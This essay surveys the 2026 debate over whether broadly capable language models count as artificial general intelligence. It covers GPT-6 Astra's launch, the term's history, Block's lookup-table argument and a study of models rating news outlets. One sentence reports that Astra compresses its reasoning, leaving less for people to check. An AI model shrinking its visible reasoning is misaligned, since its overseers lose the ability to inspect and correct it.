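# Do broadly capable AI systems count as general intelligence, and is intelligence becoming a commodity?

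## What "general intelligence" and "commodified intelligence" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general ability, unlike one that does a single kind of task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Researchers have used the term for about two decades without agreeing on how much ability, across how many kinds of task, a system needs to qualify. Many researchers and company leaders say such systems already exist. Others say today's models still lack something essential, or that the term itself is misleading. The same debate includes the claim that intelligence has become a commodity, which buyers order by the unit from whichever supplier is cheapest.

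The dispute intensified on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. NDTV, citing The Verge, reports that he added "For me personally, I do think we're there", and notes that OpenAI's own documents on Astra make no such declaration. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes another account of the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term once had legal significance because AGI would trigger a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman pointed out that this was no longer so. Before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President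 Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", but did not offer a threshold of his own.

Three days after the launch Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X, this time without qualification, that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. In March Huang had given a test for AGI, the ability to create a $1 billion company, but Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the September post did not mention it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He did, since Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February,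 according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). That incentive is a good reason to want evidence from someone else, but it doesn't make the claim false.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on the subject, compared the two statements with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The Next Web does credit Brockman with a definition, the one in OpenAI's charter. But his reported remarks contain no definition, and "fuzzy" is an odd word to use if he had one in mind. Astra's test scores alone can't settle the matter because the two sides have no agreed standard for judging them.

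### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace a human intelligence in essentially any phase of "industrial or military operations". His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. He cared that such machines could replace people, who he thought limited the scale of production and of war. The machines did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it seem to cover human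 activity in general.

The term caught on after it was coined a second time. In 2001 or 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel says in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he dropped that title because narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and did not know about Gubrud's paper, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for not using "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. He thought its opposite, "weak AI", was needlessly dismissive of programs like the chess champion Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Legg's phrase also recalled the "g factor"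 of psychology, a common ability that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

"Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", Pennachin and Goertzel's opening chapter in a 2007 book, describes AGI as a system with some self-understanding and control over itself, able to solve complex problems in a variety of contexts and to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. The system should solve problems across domains as a human can, be especially efficient in some of them, and use its general and special abilities together. It should also learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and get better at new types of problem with experience.

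The two definitions differ in how much emphasis they put on learning. Gubrud's 1997 definition mentions acquiring knowledge but mainly concerns whether the machine can do the work, while Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition centres on learning. A system that did every job in a factory but never learned anything after it was switched on would come close to meeting the first definition and would fail the second. Much of the present disagreement comes from a similar difference in emphasis.

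The name was also partly a criticism of other AI research. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that it appealed to researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had narrowed their field and who wanted to return to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, heard it as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. Some of that "narrow" work, such as research on games, later helped advance machine intelligence.

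### Breadth, depth and superintelligence

No real system, including the human mind, is completely general. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that human intelligence is "not all that general". Much of it serves vision, movement and social life, and most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but far better when the same problem is set in a familiar social situation. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further and denies that general intelligence exists at all, "artificial or natural". She told Scientific American that different problems need different abilities, which can interfere with each other. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly, and for the same reason plan poorly. Her argument is strong against the idea of a single faculty that can do everything, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that one system can handle far more kinds of problem than another.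 Goertzel's view requires only the weaker claim, because he treats generality as a matter of degree.

A system's breadth, the range of domains it can handle, is separate from its depth, how well it performs in each. A pocket calculator has superhuman depth and almost no breadth. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts it with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Google DeepMind used the same distinction in a 2023 proposal that classifies systems as narrow or general and grades their performance from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". On that scale, the chatbots of the time counted as "emerging AGI", roughly equal to an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The proposal set no minimum number of tasks that a system must handle to count as general.

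Superintelligence is ability well beyond that of the best humans. The term refers to depth of ability, so a system could be general without being close to superintelligent. People now often conflate the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains to Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence or a conscious machine.

Even careful critics can shift from one to the other. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. As Roytburg describes the list, one task is to master a new video game within hours, which tests learning, and another is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few educated adults could do. Forrester objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that seems right, at least about the screenplay.

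Breadth is also hard to judge, because a system may handle many domains at very uneven levels. Researchers say a system has a jagged profile when it is far above human level at some things and below it at others. A model may be of some use in a great many domains but match a competent adult in far fewer, so how broad it seems depends on which standard is applied.

### Models, reasoning and harnesses

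A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can use for many different kinds of task. The most common type is the large language model. Its developers first train it on vast quantities of text, adjusting the numbers inside it until it becomes good at predicting the next token, which is a small unit of text such as a word or part of one. This requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. To continue a paragraph about boiling an egg on a mountain, for example, the model has to have learned something about air pressure. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, and it will then attempt almost any task a user can describe. In a demonstration that Axios describes, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court.

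When developers say that a model "reasons", they mean that it works through intermediate steps before it answers. For example, if a user asks how many days lie between 3 September and 17 November, a model can give a number immediately, but may get it wrong. It can instead write that 27 days remain in September, that October adds 31 and November 17, and then give the total of 75. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next. The term "reasons" describes this procedure and leaves open whether the model understands what it is doing. The steps use extra tokens, so reasoning costs more than a quick reply. They can also be hard for a person to follow. Business Standard reports OpenAI's finding that Astra has learned to compress its reasoning, which leaves less for people to check.

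A harness is the software around a language model that gives it memory, tools and a way to work through long tasks. On its own, the model only takes in and returns text. The harness saves the model's notes, runs the programs it writes, passes back the results and keeps it working for hours when needed. Brockman told Stratechery that letting a model write things down in a scratchpad had worked almost unreasonably well. But adding to the harness doesn't always help. He said some of the instructions OpenAI had painstakingly written for earlier models now make Astra perform worse.

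This complicates any claim about how intelligent "a model" is. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on whether the harness kept its reasoning from one move to the next. Burnell and colleagues compare the problem to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest and because people use the whole system. That is surely the right way to judge what a product can do, but it is less satisfying for the older question of whether the model itself has general ability. "Astra is AGI" could be a claim about the model or about the whole system.

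### Three senses of commodified intelligence

In economics, a commodity is a standardised good, such as wheat of a given grade, whose units are interchangeable whoever supplies them, so sellers compete on price. "Commodified intelligence" is an umbrella term for machine cognition viewed as a cheap, interchangeable resource available on demand. Part of this idea is as old as the term AGI. Gubrud pointed out in 1997 that owners could copy a thinking machine "without a 20-year educational process", limited only by manufacturing capacity. People now make three different claims when they call intelligence a commodity.

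One meaning of "commodified intelligence" is about content. On this view, a model supplies knowledge so widely shared that it has become generic, such as the standard clause in a lease, the textbook proof, or the usual advice for a bad back. This knowledge may be very useful, but it gives nobody an edge because everybody else can have it too. The writer Venkatesh Rao's phrase "commodity intelligence" mainly has this meaning.

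Another is about the market, where suppliers sell machine cognition by the token, at falling prices, to customers who can switch. Nvidia (2026) opened its March keynote in this spirit, with a video that began "This is how intelligence is made". In his Stratechery interview with Brockman, Ben Thompson raised the worry this creates for a seller, suggesting that companies such as Microsoft want to own the layer that holds the customer's information and swap models in and out underneath it. A falling price alone doesn't make a product a commodity, since a patented drug can get cheaper every year and still have only one maker. Selling a product through several channels isn't enough either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model as available through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services as well as OpenAI's own, but all of them offer the same model from the same developer.

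The third claim comes from social criticism, where commodification means the process by which a human capacity becomes something for sale. A teacher's comments on an essay or a friend's advice used to come as part of a relationship with a particular person. Now a company sells something that does a similar job, by the unit. Critics who object to this ask what happens to the ability, and to the people who had it, once it has a price per unit, whatever that price is.

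One of these claims can be true while another is false. A free encyclopedia supplies generic knowledge without a market. A monopolist with one highly capable model could sell human skills at whatever price it chose, but there would be no commodity market in the economist's sense. If several companies sold equally good original research in mathematics, buyers might treat it as interchangeable even though it wasn't common knowledge.

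The first question is whether generality requires competence in many kinds of work, matching people on each ability, learning things nobody taught, or succeeding at most paid jobs. The second is what the idea of a commodity adds to that question or obscures about it. The price of a token does not measure what a model can do, and people who talk about cheap intelligence can easily overlook this difference. But if models turned out to be interchangeable because they all draw on the same stock of knowledge, that would be a reason to doubt that "general" is the right word for them.

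## Whether broad competence is enough

On the least demanding view, a system is general if it is good at many different kinds of thing, however it works inside. Four researchers at the University of California San Diego defended a view of this kind in Nature on 2 February 2026 and concluded that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Critics replied within days. Their best objections concern what we can conclude from competent behaviour, which philosophers were already debating long before machines were competent enough to make the question urgent.

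### The argument from breadth

Erika Johnson, who wrote up the argument for the university, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site that quotes the comment at length, give these premises:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence consists in breadth with enough depth: abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them.
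3. It does not require perfection, mastery of every domain, a human-like design or superintelligence.
4. We judge whether other people have it from what they say and do, and we should judge machines in the same way.
5. Current models perform as well as people whom everyone counts as generally intelligent.

It follows that if individual people have general intelligence, so do current models. But someone who agrees with Alison Gopnik that nobody has general intelligence could accept the rest of the argument and still deny that any machine has it. Chen and his co-authors call that view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

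The word "individual" matters too. No single person matches number theorists at number theory and physicists at physics, so the authors think it unfair to ask that of a machine. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, thought this too lenient, since the machines have data, memory and energy that no person has. The commenter likened it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. The complaint is fair as a point about efficiency, but it doesn't show that the models lack breadth.

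The paper admits that any exact threshold for how much depth is enough would be arbitrary, and relies on clear cases: people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. These cases help least with a system that has a jagged profile of abilities, because that profile resembles neither a person's nor a calculator's.

They describe three tiers of evidence and hold that models have reached the second. The lowest, "Turing-test level", covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university found that judges in a Turing test took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The second, expert tier covers gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific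 breakthroughs, which they argue can't be a condition for general intelligence, since that would disqualify nearly everybody.

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) set a lower standard for depth, arguing that the chatbots of that year had achieved the most important parts of AGI even though they still made simple mistakes in arithmetic. Older AI programs did one job, or a set of jobs that their engineers had chosen and gathered examples for. The new models could handle a wide range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of data. Through in-context learning, they could also attempt an unfamiliar task without further training if a user described it in the prompt, sometimes with a few examples. One of the essay's examples is finding "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "good" and "evil". The possible tasks therefore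 include anything a user can describe, even if the designers never thought of it.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these models with the 1945 computer ENIAC, which was slow and unreliable by later standards but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it for different jobs. The comparison works well for breadth, but they were generous about depth when they credited the models of 2023 with competence at almost any information task that people can put into words and score. Chen and his co-authors had much better models to cite as evidence.

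Agüera y Arcas has since given a reason why one kind of training should produce so much breadth. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider capacity. The phrase recalls "NP-complete", a computer science term for problems where a fast method for any one would give a fast method for a whole class. Computer scientists can prove that a problem is NP-complete, but nobody has proved anything similar about language. The claim seems to be false for people, since brain damage can take away someone's words and leave them able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. His claim is best read as an observation about how these models turned out.

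The expert tier also relies heavily on exams and benchmarks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves warned that a person who passes a law exam can usually do much else that lawyers do, while a model tuned to the exam may not be able to. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published in Nature, adds that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on close imitations. It cites a study of medical models that stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable when testers changed the conditions slightly. A model that answers correctly without the information the question depends on has probably found a shortcut.

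Others have made this argument since. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accepts that larger models perform better, but argues that this doesn't show they meet the structural requirements for general intelligence, because available benchmarks don't test for all of those requirements. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes much further, arguing that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that developers would have to copy. Even if its criticism of benchmarks is entirely right, that would remove a reason to believe in AGI but wouldn't give a reason to think AGI is impossible.

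### Hallucination, bodies and autonomy

Models sometimes produce falsehoods in completely confident language, which researchers call hallucination. Chen and his co-authors reply that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, often assert them confidently, and are still intelligent. That refutes the idea that general intelligence requires freedom from error. Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, objected that the machines' errors differ in kind from ours. Another commenter there gave a more useful version of her point: a philosophy professor can say roughly which parts of the subject they are weak on, and the warning would probably match their mistakes. A model that cannot give such a warning has a practical defect, because its users don't know when to check its answers. But the defect is in one ability, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and people vary a good deal in that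 too.

A second complaint is that models have no bodies. The authors reply that we would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hawking is a poor example because he had a body and decades of experience in the world, as Will Conner pointed out on Daily Nous. The better form of the objection is that intelligence needs feedback from an environment. The alien is a better example, but it shows only that something can be intelligent without a body. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* makes a different demand, that a general system should be able to solve physical problems such as repairing a car or untying a knot. This demand is somewhat difficult for the authors to reject, because they informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the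 cognitive tasks a human can do. Daniel Story, another commenter, noticed that they dismiss requiring tasks that involve movement as an "anthropocentric bias", although their own definition refers to humans.

Text may also leave out knowledge that has little to do with physical skill. A commenter on Leiter Reports described law professors' finding that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The suggested reason is that models learn from written judgments, while judges also act on considerations that they never write down. Another commenter cited the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label its parts. The drawings were good, but the labels were in the wrong places. Someone else replied that this was probably an engineering problem, because developers had trained the vision components separately and attached them afterwards, and guessed that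 it would be solved within one to three years. More training on images might fix the labels, but training on more published judgments would not supply the considerations that judges leave out of them.

On autonomy, the authors concede that models do not form independent goals and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user sets them a task. They compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when consulted. Conner thought this argument much too quick. He wrote that on a plausible view, a general intelligence must form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them adaptively.

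Choosing a goal is different from keeping to one. A system that loses track of a week-long project after an hour lacks something any employer would expect, which counts against its depth of competence. Most customers don't want a system to start projects nobody asked for, and whether it does so depends partly on what its developers want.

*Turing cycles*, a blog post replying to the comment, suggests that the question itself is the problem. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so models have it in one sense but not in another. This view fits the objections about errors, bodies and autonomy, since each adds to the list of things a general system should be able to do. It fits the objection from mechanism less well, because that objection would apply even to a machine that could do everything on the list.

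### Like outputs from unlike processes

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that Chen and his co-authors mistake "statistical approximation" for intelligence. Their main premise, taken from cognitive psychology, is that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. The right output therefore does not show that a system has the capacity a person would use to produce it.

They also accuse their opponents of weakening the term AGI. They say it originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, as in the formal measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. This history is partly right, since that meaning fits Pennachin and Goertzel's definition but not Gubrud's earlier one.

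Their classic illustration is an experiment published in 1964, in which the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons went on to sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concludes that they could reason flexibly about people. The example shows the danger of reading too much into one test. It is much weaker against Chen and his co-authors, who rely on success at many different tasks. Pigeons also do very little else with this ability, which gives psychologists a behavioural reason to think it is narrow. Wider testing would quickly reveal its limits.

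Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six language models the homepage text of 2,286 news sites and asked them to classify each outlet as reliable or unreliable, without defining reliability or giving examples. The researchers also asked for each outlet's political leaning and for keywords to justify the rating, and compared the answers with the ratings of two expert services, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check.

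The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did less well on the reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick did worst, wrongly rejecting 35%, followed by GPT-4o mini with 32%. Both also rated as unreliable about three-quarters of the outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check gives medium credibility. All six models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so models confuse legitimate conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that share some of its vocabulary. They don't think the difference shows a partisan preference.

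In the most telling test, the models judged sites from their web addresses alone, without seeing the homepages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 on a scale of accuracy that runs to 1, against 0.86 with the full page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 against 0.79, so reading the page barely improved its accuracy. The researchers then had models and human participants follow the same procedure, choosing criteria from a set list, retrieving content and justifying a verdict. The two groups gave priority to different criteria. The researchers coined the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording takes the place of checking.

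The study supports the claim that similar verdicts can come from different procedures, but the reply to Chen and his co-authors draws a stronger conclusion from it than the paper does. The paper's abstract says that models "may rely" on associations between words. In the reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues report a "systematic substitution" of plausibility for evaluation, and add that people often withheld judgment on doubtful outlets while models classified them confidently. Some of that confidence may come from the format, since the prompt printed in *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, gave the models only two ratings and no way to abstain. Recognising a newspaper by its address is also not obviously a failure of judgment, because an experienced editor would do the same. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were small, cheap models well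 behind the best of February 2026.

People rely on surface cues too. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had people and three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate the logic of the same online comments, some of them labeled as written by a human or an AI. The labels biased the people more than the models. Rating comments differs from rating newspapers, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it makes it harder to assume that people, unlike models, judge by reasons.

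### Block's lookup table

Pigeons and news ratings show that behaviour can mislead when the test is limited. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it could mislead even if the test had no limits. He first noted how easily people are fooled, citing Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. It imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code, by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. To rule out gullibility, Block then imagined a machine that really does give a sensible reply to anything anyone might type.

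The machine works from a list of conversations. English has a finite number of words, so two people could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Suppose a large, well-funded team writes down all those in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by asking at each point what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further reply from the judge, it searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far. The machine's replies are always sensible, yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The credit for any clever pun it makes belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

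If Block is right, behaviour alone is not enough to make a system intelligent, because how the system produces the behaviour matters too. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games look brilliant, but they are no evidence of the man's skill at chess. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself reveals its lack of intelligence, so there is no need to look inside.

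Block's example excludes one kind of process from counting as intelligent and leaves open which other kinds qualify. He did not require an intelligent machine to work as we do. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, and then learned that their minds worked quite differently from ours, he thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. He also held that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, not its makers'.

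So the thought experiment bears on today's models only if they work something like the list, and they cannot literally work that way. Suppose that a judge has just 1,000 possible remarks at each turn and that the conversation lasts 30 turns. The programmers need replies for 1,000<sup>30</sup>, or 10<sup>90</sup>, different conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. *Understanding AI* (2024) cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who makes the general point that such a list grows too fast to be more than a logical possibility. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing on Daily Nous, says the size of the list doesn't matter, because once we know that an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, how large it has to be is an open question. He then says that language models prove it can be fairly small, but this assumes they are unintelligent,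 which is the matter in dispute.

Size does matter in another way, because a system far too small to store the answers has to work them out from something more compact. That compact form might still be a subtler version of the lookup table. *Representation in large language models* (2025) considers the suggestion that a model draws at random from a table of word combinations that it built up during training. The suggestion has some support, since researchers have shown that large models can store individual training examples along with more general patterns.

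*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models -- Part I* (2024) therefore treats the idea that language models work like Block's machine as the hypothesis to rule out, and concludes that good performance alone cannot do so. Researchers also have to look at how the models learn and what happens inside them. The second part, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), reviews behavioural and internal evidence and finds, with some qualifications, that models are more than approximate lookup tables.

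One of the best-understood mechanisms inside language models is what researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, call an induction head. This part of the network searches the preceding text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a story mentions a character with the invented name "Vorlen Tasque" and later repeats "Vorlen", the induction head raises the probability that "Tasque" comes next, although that pair of words appears nowhere in the training data. This is evidence that the model uses a procedure, though a very simple one, that works on text no lookup table could have contained.

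A related complaint is that models only interpolate, filling in between examples they have seen, and cannot go beyond them. A commenter on Leiter Reports who has written a book on these questions replied that the distinction between interpolating and going beyond the examples is hard to apply. With inputs as complex as a page of text, almost anything new counts as going beyond the examples, and nobody can say exactly what the training data covered. It is more informative to ask which procedures a model has learned and how widely they work.

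A model that is more than a table may still not reason. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) rejects two philosophers' argument, based on considerations about rationality, that language models do not think. But it proposes that if models do think, they probably do so purely by association, with no rational connection between one thought and the next. This would fit the word associations that Loru and colleagues suspected. Long proofs are harder to explain this way, because choosing steps only because they sound right will eventually produce an error.

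### Whether a known mechanism is explanation enough

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), an April letter to Nature, distinguishes people from models without relying on tables. Chen and his co-authors treat both as black boxes and judge them by their outputs, but Alfredo Vannacci thinks only the human mind is a black box. He argues that we don't fully know how brains produce thought, so intelligence is the best explanation we have of what people do. We do know how language models work, he says, since engineers built them to predict tokens by statistical optimisation, and that already explains their behaviour. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing that this known mechanism cannot fully account for what a model does. In a longer Italian version, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he grants that it is often difficult to retrace how a model reached a particular answer, but says this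 makes the system complex, not mysterious.

The first of two problems with this explanation is that "statistical optimisation of token prediction" describes how developers train a model and what form its output takes, but not the procedures the model learns in training. Those procedures would explain why it gets one problem right and another wrong. Bergen, who co-wrote the original comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". An engineer who knows only the training objective cannot predict whether a model will solve a given problem, so the explanation is much less complete than Vannacci suggests.

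Another problem is that nothing could pass his test. Human behaviour presumably has a mechanism too, and neuroscientists may one day describe it in full. By Vannacci's reasoning, we would then no longer need to call people intelligent. He could answer that people would still count as intelligent whatever neuroscience discovers, because the concept of intelligence comes from them. Block considered a similar possibility when he asked what he would say if human beings turned out to work like his machine. But if people are intelligent by definition, the completeness of the explanation isn't what separates them from models.

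Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticize the everyday form of the argument, that a model is "just a next-token predictor". They say the same logic would make humans "just next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. A simple objective can produce a complicated system when complicated abilities help to meet it. Models learn from text that people wrote for many purposes, so a model that captures those purposes should predict the text better. Prediction is also central to some leading theories of the brain. And the description is out of date, since developers now also train models on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers.

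The three psychologists are equally dismissive of the objection "it's just a machine", which they think either makes cognition human by definition or needs an account of what the machine is missing. They don't claim to have shown that models think, only that this is a bad reason to deny it. They explicitly exempt critics who point to specific failures or offer a theory of what meaning requires.

### What inner differences should count

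In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the whole dispute to functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. That is closer to behaviourism, the view that Block set out to refute. Functionalists in the usual sense hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. For example, a state counts as a belief that it is raining because wet windows tend to cause it and it tends to make you take an umbrella. On this view, a system's internal workings matter a great deal, but its material and history do not.

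A functionalist can therefore agree with Quattrociocchi and colleagues that similar outputs may come from different processes, and then ask which differences matter. Slide rules and electronic calculators both multiply, though in different ways. Even Block, who has doubts about functionalism, grants with his Martian example that a different process does not by itself rule out intelligence. To show that a model lacks judgment, critics would have to identify something that judgment does in people, such as lowering confidence when evidence is thin, and show that nothing in the model does it. The reply to Chen and his co-authors begins to do this when it discusses uncertainty, but it mostly treats a difference in process as damaging in itself.

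Salvaggio has a better argument, which is that engineers designed language models to produce text that looks like a thinking person wrote it, so treating that resemblance as proof of thought is circular. Maudlin makes the same point with an analogy to fruit. You can usually tell at a glance whether something in a grocery shop grew on a tree, but a glance isn't enough once you learn that people have been stocking shops with imitations. Similarly, he says it isn't bias to ask for more evidence from a computer than from a person who gives the same answers, because we know the two came about very differently.

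This is a good reason for suspicion when the test is a human reader's impression, as with casual conversation or an essay that sounds wise. It is a much weaker reason when the output can be checked in some other way. Salvaggio accepts this for programming, since code either runs or doesn't, and the same reasoning applies to a proof that a computer has checked line by line. The case for broad competence is therefore stronger in mathematics and software than in consolation, advice or the assessment of newspapers, and these softer fields are a large part of what most people mean by general intelligence.

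### What has changed since February 2026

Some factual claims in the reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues now look outdated. They wrote that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning, or work that requires many dependent steps. Five months later, Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, described how Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language into another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that among research tasks its agents received that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March.

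They also played down the mathematics. Models had by then solved some of the open problems associated with Paul Erdős, but the reply cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that they were mainly recombining known techniques quickly, and that some of the problems were unsolved only because few people had tried them. By September Tao and other Fields medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, and in November there was an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians had tried to prove. Chen and his co-authors thought models didn't need to reach the superhuman tier, but in mathematics it is no longer clearly beyond them.

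Other parts of the reply have held up better. A human colleague who completed only 46% of such tasks would need close supervision, and so would an agent with that record. In Sumner's project, a person chose the goal and oversaw the work, so the dependence on people for "task formulation, evaluation, and correction" has shrunk but not disappeared. The reply's economic evidence, such as Daron Acemoglu's forecast of small productivity gains, was always weaker support, because even a very capable technology can produce small gains if adoption is slow.

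Goertzel remains unconvinced, and better scores may not change his mind. He told Musser that he uses Astra but finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His complaint makes more sense as a claim about where new ideas come from than as a test of human-level competence, since a system that could do everything Goertzel can, and faster, would meet a very high standard.

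The question about process also remains, in a more practical form. Two systems that have given the same answers so far may differ on the next question, and knowing how each works is one of the few ways to predict this. For example, a model that rates newspapers by their addresses may now give the same ratings as one that rates them by their articles, but the ratings could differ if a newspaper's new owner changed its articles and kept its address.

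## Comparing a model with people, ability by ability

Chen and his co-authors relied on clear cases because they had no exact threshold for how much depth is enough. Other researchers have tried to be more precise by dividing human intelligence into separate abilities and comparing a system with people on each. They take much of their method from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities with tests. "General intelligence" had a technical meaning in that field about a century before the first large language models.

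### The g factor and the abilities beneath it

The g factor goes back to 1904, when the British psychologist Charles Spearman found that even mental tests with little in common tend to rank people in a similar order. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that a single quantity, g, explains it.

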